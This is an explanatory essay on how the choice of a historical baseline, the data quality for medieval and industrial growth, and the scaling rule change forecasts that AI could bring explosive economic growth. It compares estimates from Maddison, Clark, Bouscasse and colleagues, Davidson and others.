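# Choosing a historical baseline when arguing from past growth accelerations to much faster future growth

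## What is the argument from past growth accelerations?

The argument from past growth accelerations is that world economic growth has sped up greatly before and could do so again, this time through artificial intelligence (AI). For most of recorded history, living standards rose too slowly for anyone to notice within a lifetime. Growth then sped up tenfold or more around the Industrial Revolution, the move to machine production that began in Britain in the eighteenth century.

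The economist Clancy (2026) thinks the argument is overstated but sets it out with figures in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* Between 1252 and 1652, output per person in the UK (real GDP divided by population) grew by about 0.07% a year. Growth then began to accelerate, and from 1850 to 1913 output per person grew by about 1.02% a year, roughly fifteen times as fast. Proponents add that someone in the 1700s who heard a forecast of such growth would have wrongly thought it absurd, since nothing in the preceding centuries looked like it, and that a person who dismisses a tenfold rise in growth today may be making the same mistake.

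The retort applies to several current predictions from people close to AI development, which Moll and Imas (2026) list in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could push growth to about 10% to 15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Anthropic's own research institute is more guarded. Its *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models three paths to 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year only on the path labelled extreme.

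### Four choices inside the argument

To forecast growth in the 2030s from medieval England, a forecaster has to choose an earlier baseline growth rate (the rate that counts as normal before the takeoff), the acceleration that followed, a baseline growth rate for today, and a scaling rule for applying the past jump to the present economy. Any of these four choices can change the conclusion.

The acceleration factor (the growth rate after a takeoff divided by the rate before it) depends heavily on the earlier baseline because that baseline is so small. Dividing 1.02% by 0.07% gives a factor of about 15. If the true medieval rate had been 0.2%, a difference no one alive at the time could have noticed, the factor would be about 5.

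The argument also depends on which acceleration one uses. *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, by the economist Halperin, describes growth as rising in steps: 0.01% a year at first, 0.1% from about 1750, 1% from about 1870, and 2% in the modern era. The first two increases were tenfold, but the most recent was only a doubling. Across all three, the growth rate rose 200-fold.

At least two growth rates could serve as today's baseline. Output per person in the richest economies grows at about 2% a year, while total world output grows at about 3%. Multiplying by 15 gives 30% for the first and 45% for the second. The second calculation mixes two measures, because the factor of 15 comes from output per person and the 3% includes population growth.

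The choice of scaling rule makes the largest difference. Growth in Britain rose by 0.95 percentage points, and adding that increase to today's 2%, rather than multiplying, gives just under 3%. Clancy's preferred rule, which measures the jump against the normal year-to-year variation in growth, gives 2.8%. So undisputed figures from one country's history can give results from 2.8% to 45% a year.

### Growth arithmetic

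Growth compounds. An economy of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches 102 after one year and 104.04 after two, and the extra 0.04 is growth on the previous year's growth. This effect hardly matters over a few years but dominates over decades, so small differences in growth rates eventually produce very large differences in wealth.

Growth rates are easy to compare as doubling times, the number of years an economy needs to double. For low rates, the doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. British output per person would take about 1,000 years to double at 0.07% a year and about 69 years at 1.02%. It rose by about a third in the four centuries to 1652 and by nearly 90% in the 63 years to 1913.

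Total output can grow while output per person stays the same. If a village doubles both its population and its harvest, total output doubles but there is no more food per person. If population grows by 1% a year and output per person by 2%, total output grows by just over 3%. Growth before the Industrial Revolution was usually close to the village example. Halperin explains that when wages rose, more children survived, and the larger population pushed wages back towards subsistence. A long record of total output therefore shows growth even in centuries when living standards barely changed.

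The usual measure of total world output is gross world product (GWP). Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, relied mainly on GWP. In the data he used, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The rise from 0.3% to 3% is also an acceleration ending in the industrial era, but it covers a different quantity, period and territory from Clancy's fifteenfold acceleration.

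World growth also differs from frontier growth, the growth of output per person in the technologically leading economies. Economists usually take the United States as the frontier, and its output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Poorer countries can grow faster than that by adopting technology already used elsewhere, which economists call catch-up growth. Suppose the world held one rich country producing 60 units a year and one poorer country producing 40, both with stable populations. If the rich country grows by 2% and the poorer one by 5%, world output rises from 100 to 103.2, so world growth is 3.2% even though frontier growth is only 2%. A forecast of GWP growth therefore combines forecasts of frontier growth, catch-up growth and population growth.

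### What counts as explosive growth

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth in GWP of more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments on both sides, use the same threshold but require GWP in a given year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 60 and output rose to 90 the following year, growth that year would be 50%, but the world would still be poorer than before the disaster.

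Other thresholds are also used, and some are harder to meet than others. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, Besiroglu asked for at least ten times the past century's annual growth rate, sustained for at least a decade. For output per person, that means about 20% a year. This rate is lower than Davidson's, but a decade of it multiplies output by six, whereas growth at 30% could stop after a single year. Clancy calculated that ten years at 20% would produce about as much progress as 90 years at the usual 2%, roughly the time it once took to get from covered wagons to rocket ships. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs prediction tournaments, used a lower threshold of world economic growth above 15% in any one year before 2100, according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Two forecasters who give different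 odds of "explosive" or "transformative" growth may simply be using different definitions.

The table gives the result of holding four rates steady for 15 and for 30 years.

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (today = 1) | Size after 30 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 | 66 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 | 2,620 |

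If these were growth rates for output per person, someone who earns £40,000 now and whose income kept pace with the average would earn about £72,000 after 30 years at 2%, £173,000 at 5%, £2.6 million at 15% and £105 million at 30%. Davidson (2021) notes in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that raising growth from 3% to 30% would shorten the world economy's doubling time from 20–30 years to two or three.

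There are real cases near the middle of the table. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) compares Anthropic's three scenarios, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year, to recent history. It describes the middle scenario as close to US growth in the late 1990s, when the spread of broadband internet raised growth to around 5%. It describes the fastest as similar to the long boom that turned China from a poor farming country into an advanced industrial one. But China grew more slowly than that. Davidson puts its average growth at 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, and an economy growing at 15.4% would grow as much in about 25 years as China did in those 40. China was also catching up, so it could import methods that the most advanced economies have to invent.

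### Levels before rates

Moll and Imas recommend predicting how much richer people will be in 15 years, then converting that prediction to an annual growth rate. Doubling incomes in that time would take growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the frontier rate. Growth of 16.6% a year would raise incomes tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would arrive at much lower growth rates this way than by guessing rates directly.

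Growth would also have to rise gradually from its current rate, so the rates needed later would be higher. An economy that grew 2% a year for the first five years would then need to grow about 6% a year for the next ten to reach twice its starting size by year 15, or nearly 25% a year to reach ten times its starting size.

The exercise is a good check on whether a forecaster means what the number implies, but it is weaker as evidence that the number is wrong. Halperin estimates that people today are about ten times richer than their great-great-great-grandparents. Those ancestors would hardly have named today's income if asked to imagine a plausible future level. The historical argument is that this kind of disbelief is unreliable, so finding a hundredfold rise in 30 years preposterous is not much of a reason to reject it. Moll and Imas argue on economic grounds instead. They accept that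 standard growth theory permits double-digit rates, but argue that the conditions for them will probably not hold in the next 10 to 15 years.

### Rebuttal or forecast

People use the historical argument for two purposes. One is to rebut the view that explosive growth is too far outside experience to take seriously. The other is to forecast how fast growth will become, when, and with what probability.

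Davidson began his study by asking whether economics gave strong grounds for dismissing an estimate by his colleague Ajeya Cotra. She had put roughly even odds on there being AI by 2050 capable of driving GWP growth to 20% or 30% a year. Davidson found that past data do not show that GWP will keep growing at about 3% until 2100, which would have ruled out her estimate. One objection is that 30% is far beyond anything on record. He replied that the same was true of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900, so anyone who relied on this objection would have been wrong repeatedly. In what he calls the "ignorance story", growth has risen greatly in the past and nobody is sure why, so nobody should rule out another rise.

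This works as a rebuttal, and the sceptics mostly accept it. In the 2023 debate, Besiroglu used the earlier accelerations to argue that explosive growth shouldn't be given a very low starting probability and that the case for it should be judged on its merits. Clancy agreed that the precedents were a good reason to think there was "some chance it could happen again". But assuming AI could do most or all human work, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65%, while Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Since they accepted the same precedents, the precedents alone can't account for either estimate.

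A forecast needs a cause, a success rate and a timescale, which the rebuttal can do without. Clancy pointed out that nobody attributes the earlier accelerations to a sudden influx of intelligence into the economy, and that US growth stayed near 2% while electricity and computers remade daily life. The retort about the 1700s cites one occasion when people were wrong to doubt that great change was coming, but omits the many occasions when such doubts were right. The British acceleration took about two centuries to settle at its new rate, and by Davidson's figures GWP growth took about five centuries to climb from 0.3% to 3%, whereas predictions for the 2030s fit a rise of similar size into a decade or so. When Davidson estimated the probability of explosive growth this century, he multiplied the chance that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by the chance that it would then cause such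 growth, and did not use the acceleration factor of the Industrial Revolution.

Evidence on the missing pieces is thin, so conclusions depend heavily on people's initial beliefs. Clancy returned to the dispute in Asterisk in August 2026 and concluded that the arguments on both sides are too weak to change those beliefs by much. Past growth is one of the few things a forecaster can base an initial belief on, and that use requires a precise historical record. Large errors in the medieval figures don't undermine the rebuttal, because growth left its old range whether it accelerated by a factor of 5 or 50. But a forecaster who multiplies today's 2% growth by that factor gets 10% a year in the first case and 100% in the second.

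## How fast did economies grow before the past accelerations, and how sure are the figures?

Only ten countries compiled official statistics on national income before the Second World War, according to the economic historian Angus Maddison in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD* (2003). Scholars reconstructed growth rates for earlier periods long afterwards, using censuses, wages, rents and tax records, or assumptions where no records survive.

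These reconstructions leave little doubt that growth was slow before the Industrial Revolution, but their estimates of the actual rate are much less reliable, and any acceleration factor depends on that rate.

### Counting people

Estimates of early world output start with population. Maddison considered population the best-documented quantity before 1820 and the most important, since output then grew mainly because there were more people. David Roodman, who built a model of long-run growth for Open Philanthropy, relied on the same fact, which means that a population estimate provides most of the information needed to estimate gross world product (GWP).

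But the population figures are weak too. Newberry (2023) compared six datasets in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?* and judged the quality of all long-run estimates "surprisingly poor". Genetic evidence is too imprecise and archaeological evidence too patchy, so scholars mostly make educated guesses region by region. The most influential guesses are in a 1978 book by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who based their figure for the period before 10,000 BCE partly on how densely gorillas live today. Many later scholars, including Maddison, reused figures from that book, which itself drew on work from decades earlier.

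Agreement between datasets is therefore weak evidence that they are correct. In *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998), the economist J. Bradford De Long noted that the population estimates he had found were close together, with one exception, but that this did not make them correct. The exception was a figure for 5000 BCE about eight times as high as the others. On the usual figures, world population grew by an average of about 0.07% a year between 5000 BCE and 1345. Using the higher figure lowers that average to about 0.04%, so a single disputed estimate nearly halves the growth rate over more than six thousand years.

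Newberry's summary of the best available dataset gives typical population growth of about zero for hunter-gatherers, 0.1% a year for farming societies and 1% a year since the Industrial Revolution. The tenfold increase from farming societies to the industrial era does not depend on any estimates of income.

### Maddison's incomes

Most charts of long-run growth are based on Maddison's estimates of income per person. For the years from 1820 onwards, he could draw on a large body of research into individual countries' past output. For earlier years, he wrote, the documentation is weaker and "the element of conjecture bigger".

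Much of the conjecture in Maddison's figures consists of growth rates and income levels that he assumed. Brezis (2001), reviewing Maddison's *The World Economy*, gives several examples. For Austria, Denmark, Finland and Sweden, Maddison assumed that income per person grew by 0.17% a year from 1500 to 1820. For Canada, Australia and New Zealand, he assumed an income of $400 a year in 1500, 1600 and 1700. For the Americas and the area of the former Soviet Union, he assumed about $400 throughout the first thousand years CE. These are 1990 international dollars, which adjust for inflation and for price differences between countries. Brezis thought Maddison was the best person to make such guesses, but worried that a first guess would influence all later research, even after many corrections.

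Maddison's world totals combine these assumptions with better evidence. *The World Economy* (Maddison, 2001) estimates that since the year 1000, population has risen 22-fold, income per person 13-fold and total output nearly 300-fold. According to the OECD, which published the book, population rose 5.6-fold and income per person 8.5-fold after 1820. Dividing 13 by 8.5 implies that income per person rose about 53% between 1000 and 1820, or 0.05% a year, compared with 1.2% a year from 1820 to 1998.

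According to the OECD's summary of the book, population grew by a sixth over the first millennium and income per person did not grow at all. The lack of income growth comes partly from Maddison's $400 assumption, so a forecaster can't treat it as a finding.

The economic historian Gregory Clark calls all the figures before 1820 "fictions" in *A. Maddison*, a review of one of Maddison's later books. Of the 27 incomes that Maddison lists for the year 1000, 26 lie between $400 and $450. Clark calculates that $400 would have bought about three-quarters of a kilogram of bread a day, or 1,500 calories, leaving nothing for clothing, fuel or shelter. Surviving groups of hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators typically eat about 2,340 calories a day, much of it as meat, which costs more than bread. Clark also calculates that a country with an income of $400 would have paid an unskilled worker the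 equivalent of 1.55 kilograms of bread a day, but English farm labourers earned the equivalent of 7 kilograms in 1209 and 9 kilograms in the 1440s.

The assumed starting income matters for the baseline because it determines the growth rate. If people lived on $400 in the year 1000 and on much more in 1820, incomes must have grown in between. Clark argues that if Maddison had set subsistence at $700, his figures would show no growth at all between the year 1 and 1820. This criticism undermines Maddison's figures but not the claim that growth accelerated, because a richer Middle Ages means slower growth before 1820 and a larger acceleration afterwards.

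Readers of a chart can't easily tell which parts are conjecture. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* combines three sources in one continuous line from the year 1 to 2025: World Bank data from 1990 onward, growth rates from Maddison's successors at the University of Groningen for 1820 to 1989, and Maddison's own growth rates before that.

Those successors have improved parts of the record, but the ancient evidence remains very thin. According to Asterisk's *GDP*, the current income estimates for the year 1 all come from a 2009 paper on the Roman Empire. The paper relied on a single wheat price for Roman Egypt covering about a century, and three sources for unskilled wages. Converting its result from wheat into dollars again required assuming that subsistence was worth $400.

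### Inferring income from population

To extend the record much further back, De Long plotted Maddison's estimates of average world income since 1820 against the growth rate of world population. He found that the two rose together closely before the Second World War, with income per person $1,165 higher when population growth was one percentage point higher. He then assumed that the same relationship held earlier, and estimated income in each period from its population growth rate.

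This relies on the link between wages and surviving children that Halperin describes, which economists call Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus. With plenty of food and land, a pre-industrial population can grow by about 2.5% a year, as European settlers in the Americas did. World population grew at less than a thirtieth of that rate for thousands of years, so De Long concluded that most people had barely enough to live on. Skeletal evidence supports his conclusion, since adult men in pre-industrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches, six inches shorter than men today, and their heights show no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age.

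De Long's method is reasonable for judging how poor people were, but it cannot test whether income growth sped up, because he calculated income from population growth. Whenever population growth rises in his series, income rises automatically. If a forecaster finds that output and population accelerated together in these data, the finding partly reflects De Long's assumption. Newberry still prefers the plainest version of the series to Maddison's for world income, mainly because Maddison's regional figures do not add up to a reliable world total. When Equitable Growth reprinted the paper in 2014, De Long said his thinking on many of the issues had changed since 1998.

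In his preferred version, De Long also multiplied the growth of income since 1800 by four. Standard figures value past and present output at fixed prices, which misses the benefit of goods that did not exist in the past. De Long estimated that about three-quarters of today's spending goes on such goods, and on that basis he chose, in his words "somewhat arbitrarily", the factor of four. This adjustment adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth over the two centuries.

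The economist William Nordhaus used the price of light to show how much growth figures can miss when they don't fully account for improvements in quality. In 1800 an average worker had to work 5.4 hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, roughly what a modern low-energy bulb gives out in an hour. By 1992 the same amount took less than half a second of work. Conventional figures show American wages growing about 1.4% a year over that period. Asterisk reports that Nordhaus's adjustments for quality raise this to about 2% in a cautious version and 2.8% in a bolder one.

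Correcting for new goods raises the estimated growth rate after the takeoff, and with it the acceleration factor. The same correction applies to growth today, so multiplying an uncorrected modern 2% by a factor based on corrected nineteenth-century growth mixes two measures.

### The English record

England has the best pre-industrial data of any country, but scholars still disagree about whether its economy grew in that period. Stephen Broadberry and his co-authors estimated output directly, by adding up what farms, industries and services produced. Their figures, published in 2015, replaced Maddison's for Britain. They show slow but steady growth in output per person from 1270, when the series begins.

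Wage data suggest that English output per person may not have grown before 1800, as other estimates show. According to Clark, neither rural nor urban workers in England gained any real income between 1550 and 1800, even as the share of people living in towns rose from 3.5% to 20.3%. Both records could be right if people worked longer hours, since output per person would then rise while pay per day stayed the same. Some historians believe this "Industrious Revolution" happened, but Clark sees very little direct evidence for it.

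Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, tried to date the start of growth by separating the effects of technology from those of plague. They estimated productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from given amounts of land, labour and capital. Wages alone are a poor guide to productivity. When the Black Death killed much of the population in the fourteenth century, each surviving worker had more land, so wages rose even though farming methods had not improved.

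Their basic equation for real wages is

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the wage, a is productivity, l is the number of workers (all in logarithms) and φ is a constant. The term α measures how strongly extra workers push wages down. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death itself, by comparing wages and population in the 1340s and the 1360s, and got 0.70. With that value, halving the population raises wages by about 62% with no change in productivity. Any rise in wages beyond what the change in population explains counts as productivity growth.

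England had almost exactly the same wages and population in 1630 as in 1300, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity had not grown in between. After 1630, wages were higher than the earlier relationship between wages and population would predict, and the gap kept widening. Using their full model, they estimate that productivity growth was zero until about 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 (about 0.2% a year) and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860 (about 0.5% a year).

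Estimates of growth before 1600 have wide error margins, yet this is where precision matters most to the acceleration argument. In the simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, the 95% range for growth in that period is −1% to 2% a decade, or −0.1% to 0.2% a year, which includes both zero and 0.07% a year. The date when growth began is also uncertain. Bouscasse and colleagues give 1600 as the most likely decade, but in their simple model the chance that growth began before 1640 is only 60%.

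The estimates have also changed from draft to draft. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) puts productivity growth at 4% a decade between 1600 and 1810. A 2023 draft puts it at 3% until 1760, and the version published in 2025 puts it at 2%. Changing one assumption affects the nineteenth-century estimate even more. The simple model gives growth of 19% a decade after 1810, while the full model gives 5%, largely because the full model separates productivity growth from the effect of steam power making land less important to production.

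Other methods produce different estimates. Clark's own series, which he built from wages, rents and other prices, implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that productivity in farming alone rose 162% over the same period.

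### A slower Industrial Revolution

Estimates of growth during the Industrial Revolution have also changed. Scholars in the 1950s and 1960s found a sharp take-off in British industry around 1770. In the early 1980s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley separately concluded that growth had been much slower. Earlier scholars had given too much weight to cotton and iron, which grew very fast but made up a small part of the economy. Between 1770 and 1815, cotton output rose by about 2,200%, while output in most other industries rose by 40% to 200%.

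Harley cut the estimate of industrial growth by about a third, to between 1.5% and 1.7% a year from 1770 to 1815 and about 3% from 1815 to 1841. Output per person grew much more slowly, at about 0.33% and 0.86% a year in the two periods, because agriculture and services lagged behind industry and the population grew fast. Crafts's first estimate of industrial growth was higher than Harley's, but by 1992 the two agreed on about 1.5% for the earlier period and 3% for the later one.

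The historians Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected that these figures leave out too much. Crafts had assumed that services grew no faster than industry, despite large changes in transport and finance. Small new firms also often left no records. Berg and Hudson argued that these problems all lower the estimate, so the errors do not cancel out. Most economic historians have nevertheless accepted a gradual acceleration.

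A lower estimate of British growth after 1770 implies faster growth before it. If income per person in 1830 is set at 100, growth of 1% a year since 1770 means it was 55 in 1770, while growth of 0.5% means it was 74. The extra 19 must have come from growth in earlier centuries. Bouscasse and colleagues draw the same inference from the work of Crafts and Harley. The lower estimate raises the pre-industrial baseline and reduces the acceleration factor, whereas Clark's criticism of Maddison has the opposite effect.

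The choice of end date also becomes more important. Growth was 0.33% a year from 1770 to 1815, about five times the medieval rate of 0.07%, and 1.02% from 1850 to 1913, about 15 times the medieval rate. The most famous decades of the Industrial Revolution account for only a small part of the rise in growth that people attribute to it.

### Running modern growth backwards

One argument for a large acceleration requires almost no early data. People need a minimum income to buy enough food to survive. If incomes had always grown as fast as they do now, people in the fairly recent past would have been below that minimum. The economist Lant Pritchett made this argument in a 1997 paper, and Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's study of explosive growth, considers it "quite definitive".

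Jones puts US income per person today at about 100 times the starvation threshold. At today's growth rate of 2% a year, income takes about 233 years to rise a hundredfold, so if it had always grown that fast, Americans would have been at the starvation threshold in the 1790s. At 1.02% a year, the British rate from 1850 to 1913, they would have been there in the 1570s. Since people were alive before then, growth must have been much slower for most of history.

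The argument also limits how high the baseline can be. Maddison estimates British income in 1820 at $1,706. Even if people in 1252 had lived at his subsistence level of $400, income would have grown by only 0.26% a year over those 568 years. If they lived on at least twice that, which is Clark's estimate for hunter-gatherers, the maximum falls to about 0.13%. Growth of 1.02% is about four times the first limit and about eight times the second. The British acceleration factor, measured from average growth over those centuries, was therefore at least four and probably higher.

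But the argument sets no lower limit on past growth. Average growth could have been 0.1%, 0.01% or zero without anyone starving, and each rate gives a very different acceleration factor. The argument also doesn't show whether growth sped up gradually over many centuries or jumped in the nineteenth century. It is strong evidence that growth accelerated, but a forecaster who wants to multiply today's growth by a historical factor needs another source for that factor.

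### What a 15% error does

Clancy's British figures show most clearly how sensitive the factor is. At 0.07% growth a year, an income of 100 in 1252 becomes only 132 in 1652. The estimated growth rate depends on the ratio between these two incomes, both of which are uncertain.

A modest error in comparing medieval and early modern incomes produces a threefold range in the estimated acceleration. The original estimate, based on an income ratio of 1.32, was a factor of 15. If that ratio is 15% too high, the true ratio is 1.15, the baseline growth rate is about 0.035% a year, and the acceleration to 1.02% is a factor of 29. If it is 15% too low, the true ratio is 1.52, the baseline is about 0.105%, and the factor is about 10. Multiplying today's 2% growth by these factors gives anything from about 20% to nearly 60% a year.

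Larger errors are plausible. Maddison recorded the same income per person for Italy in 1500, 1600 and 1700, with a slight rise by 1820, while the economic historians Giovanni Federico and Paolo Malanima found that real wages in the north and centre fell by nearly half between 1500 and 1800. If British income in 1652 was no higher than in 1252, the baseline growth rate is zero and the acceleration factor is infinite. If the true ratio of 1652 income to 1252 income was twice the recorded one, the baseline is about 0.24% a year and the factor is about 4.

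Davidson argued that a rise in world growth from 0.3% to 3% makes a further rise to 30% conceivable. Jones objected that if we chose an earlier period with growth of 0.03%, the same reasoning would make growth of 300% conceivable. Davidson accepted that the ratio is sensitive to the choice of baseline and said this made him less inclined to rely on it. But he proposed that a growth rate should count as a baseline only if societies sustained it through several consecutive doublings of GWP, which would stop a forecaster from picking an unusually stagnant century.

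Davidson's rule works better for total output than for output per person. At 0.3% a year, total output doubles in about 230 years, so recorded history covers several doublings. At 0.07% a year, output per person takes about 1,000 years to double, so the 400 years of British data cover less than half of one doubling. Almost no pre-industrial record of output per person is long enough to meet an equivalent standard.

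### Was growth already unusual by 1700?

A baseline can also be wrong because its period includes the start of the acceleration. This problem came up in an online dispute over *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. He argued that world output in 1700 still seemed to be on its trend since antiquity, although European powers already ruled much of the Americas. He took this as a sign that power can shift decisively before anything unusual appears in growth figures.

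A commenter replied that growth had been unusual well before 1700, especially in Britain. From Maddison's population data, the commenter calculated these annual growth rates:

| Population | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards if it lasted. The commenter noted that growth at that rate from 5000 BCE to 1000 CE would have multiplied the population about 4,000 times, whereas the usual estimates are closer to 50 times.

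Kokotajlo answered with estimates of gross world product, in which growth had exceeded 0.14% a year in several earlier centuries and reached 0.47% in the half-century before 1350. On those figures, an observer would have had no clear sign of a new era until about 1700. But the estimates show the world economy growing unusually fast up to 1350, even though the Black Death reached England in 1348, so they are not reliable over periods that short. Kokotajlo set that spike aside as recovery from earlier disasters. The commenter replied that a longer period, such as 1000 to 1500, includes both the disasters and the recoveries, and growth over that period was still high by past standards.

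Averaged over longer periods, Kokotajlo's own figures support the commenter. GWP grew about 0.06% a year in the first millennium, 0.10% from 1000 to 1500 and 0.27% from 1500 to 1700. Kokotajlo partly conceded, writing that the Industrial Revolution now seemed to him weaker evidence that decisive change can come before growth visibly speeds up.

The dispute is a reason to end the baseline period before about 1600. Clancy's window runs to 1652, so if Bouscasse and colleagues are right about the date, it includes about 50 years in which productivity was already growing. A window ending in 1700 or 1760 would include much more of the acceleration it is supposed to precede. However, the evidence gets worse as the end date moves earlier.

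### The factors side by side

The table applies the different choices to the figures above. The factors come from unrounded rates where those are available.

| Place and measure | Earlier growth (per year) | Later growth (per year) | Acceleration factor | Source of the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, output per person | 0.07% (1252–1652) | 1.02% (1850–1913) | 15 | Clancy |
| The same, with a 15% error in the early income ratio | 0.035% to 0.105% | 1.02% (1850–1913) | 29 to 10 | Calculated from Clancy |
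| UK, then the US frontier, output per person | 0.07% (1252–1652) | 2% (modern era) | 29 | Clancy, Halperin |
| England, productivity | 0% (1250–1590) | 0.5% (1810–1860) | Undefined | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| England, productivity | 0.2% (1600–1800) | 0.5% (1810–1860) | 2.5 | Bouscasse and colleagues |
| World, output per person | 0.05% (1000–1820) | 1.2% (1820–1998) | 23 | Calculated from Maddison |
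| World, total output | 0.22% (1000–1820) | 2.2% (1820–1998) | 10 | Calculated from Maddison |
| World, total output | 0.015% (1–1000) | 2.2% (1820–1998) | 140 | Calculated from Maddison |
| World, total output | 0.3% (around 1400) | 3% (shortly after 1900) | 10 | Davidson |
| Halperin's first step | 0.01% (before 1750) | 0.1% (from 1750) | 10 | Halperin |
| Halperin's second step | 0.1% (from 1750) | 1% (from 1870) | 10 | Halperin |
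| Halperin's third step | 1% (from 1870) | 2% (modern era) | 2 | Halperin |

The two Maddison rows that start in 1000 cover the same world and the same years, but growth sped up by a factor of 23 in output per person and only 10 in total output. The factor for total output is lower because it also reflects population growth, which rose less than sixfold, from about 0.17% a year before 1820 to about 0.97% afterward. Starting in the year 1 instead raises the factor for total output to 140, but that figure depends on a millennium for which Maddison largely assumed incomes.

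Halperin's growth rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 2% a year are too round to use as measurements. Halperin also estimates that our great-great-great-grandparents were about twice as rich as people in the time of Jesus. Growth of 0.01% a year until 1750 and 0.1% until 1870 would have made them only about a third richer. A doubling needs average growth of nearly 0.04% a year, which is several times his starting rate. The rates are a fair sketch of how growth rose in stages, but the 200-fold total increase in the growth rate depends heavily on the first figure, which is the least certain.

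For the last step, by contrast, historians have real national accounts on both sides, but growth only doubled. Britain also has fairly good records for 1770–1815 and 1850–1913, and its growth in output per person rose about threefold between those periods. Nearly all the factors of 10 or more in the table are calculated from a starting growth rate that comes mainly from the centuries before 1750, for which scholars had to estimate from fragments or make assumptions. The exception is Halperin's second step, but its 0.1% is a round figure, well below the 0.33% a year that Harley found for Britain between 1770 and 1815. Nobody has measured a tenfold acceleration with good data at both ends, though the large factors may still be right, since the subsistence argument shows that early growth was very slow.

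For output per person, the British factor of 15 is a reasonable central figure, but small errors alone could put it anywhere from 10 to 30. Sources agree more closely on a factor of about 10 for total world output, although they share much of the same population data. The historical record is not precise enough to support quoting either factor as a single number.

### Today's baseline

Economists know current growth much more precisely than medieval growth. At 2% a year, output per person rises about 19.5-fold in 150 years. If historians had that ratio wrong by 15%, the true growth rate would still be between about 1.9% and 2.1%. That is an error of about a twentieth in the growth rate, whereas the same 15% error changes the medieval rate by half.

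The remaining choice is between a baseline of 2%, for output per person at the frontier, and one of about 3%, for total world output. Each should be multiplied by a factor for the same quantity, so 2% goes with the British factor for output per person and 3% with the factor for total world output. With the central factors of 15 and 10, both calculations give 30%. This agreement is partly luck, because a British factor of 10 or 29 would have given 20% or 58%.

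## Should a past acceleration be applied today as a ratio, a difference or a number of standard deviations?

The forecast of 30% a year comes from applying the past acceleration as a ratio. A forecaster who accepts every British figure and keeps 2% as today's baseline growth rate can still get about 3% by choosing another scaling rule.

Let *b* be growth in output per person before the takeoff (0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652), *a* growth after it (1.02% from 1850 to 1913) and *m* growth today (2%). The competing rules are:

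- Ratio: *m* × (*a* ÷ *b*) = 2% × 14.6 = 29%
- Difference: *m* + (*a* − *b*) = 2% + 0.95% = 2.95%
- Standard deviations: *m* + [(*a* − *b*) ÷ *s*(past)] × *s*(today) = 2.8%, on Clancy's estimate

The standard deviation here is roughly how far growth in a typical year is from the long-run average. It is *s*(past) for the pre-industrial economy and *s*(today) for the modern one. The last rule converts the British acceleration into a number of past standard deviations, then adds the same number of modern standard deviations to today's growth.

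Each rule keeps a different feature of the British acceleration the same.

| Scaling rule | Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 30 years (today = 1) | What matches the British case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio | 29% | 2.7 years | 2,100 | How many times faster the economy grows |
| Difference | 2.95% | 24 years | 2.4 | How far incomes pull ahead of the old trend |
| Standard deviations | 2.8% | 25 years | 2.3 | How far the new average stands out from ordinary yearly swings |

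The difference rule gives a much smaller increase in growth than the ratio rule, but it reproduces the past acceleration's proportional effect on incomes. A century of growth at 1.02% leaves incomes about two and a half times as high as a century at 0.07%, and a century at 2.95% has the same effect relative to a century at 2%.

None of the rules matches what most forecasters say. The ratio rule gives growth close to Aschenbrenner's 30%, well above the 10% to 15% that Amodei expects. The difference and standard-deviation rules give less than even the sceptics Moll and Imas, who consider 4% to 5% a reasonable expectation for the next 10 to 15 years. They describe growth at that rate as massive.

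### Clancy's argument from ordinary years

In the first part of the essay, Clancy answers the retort about disbelief in the 1700s by comparing how often single years of very fast growth occurred then and now. Clancy claims that years with growth at ten times the long-run average were "relatively common" at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and that years at ten times the world's long-run average are much rarer today.

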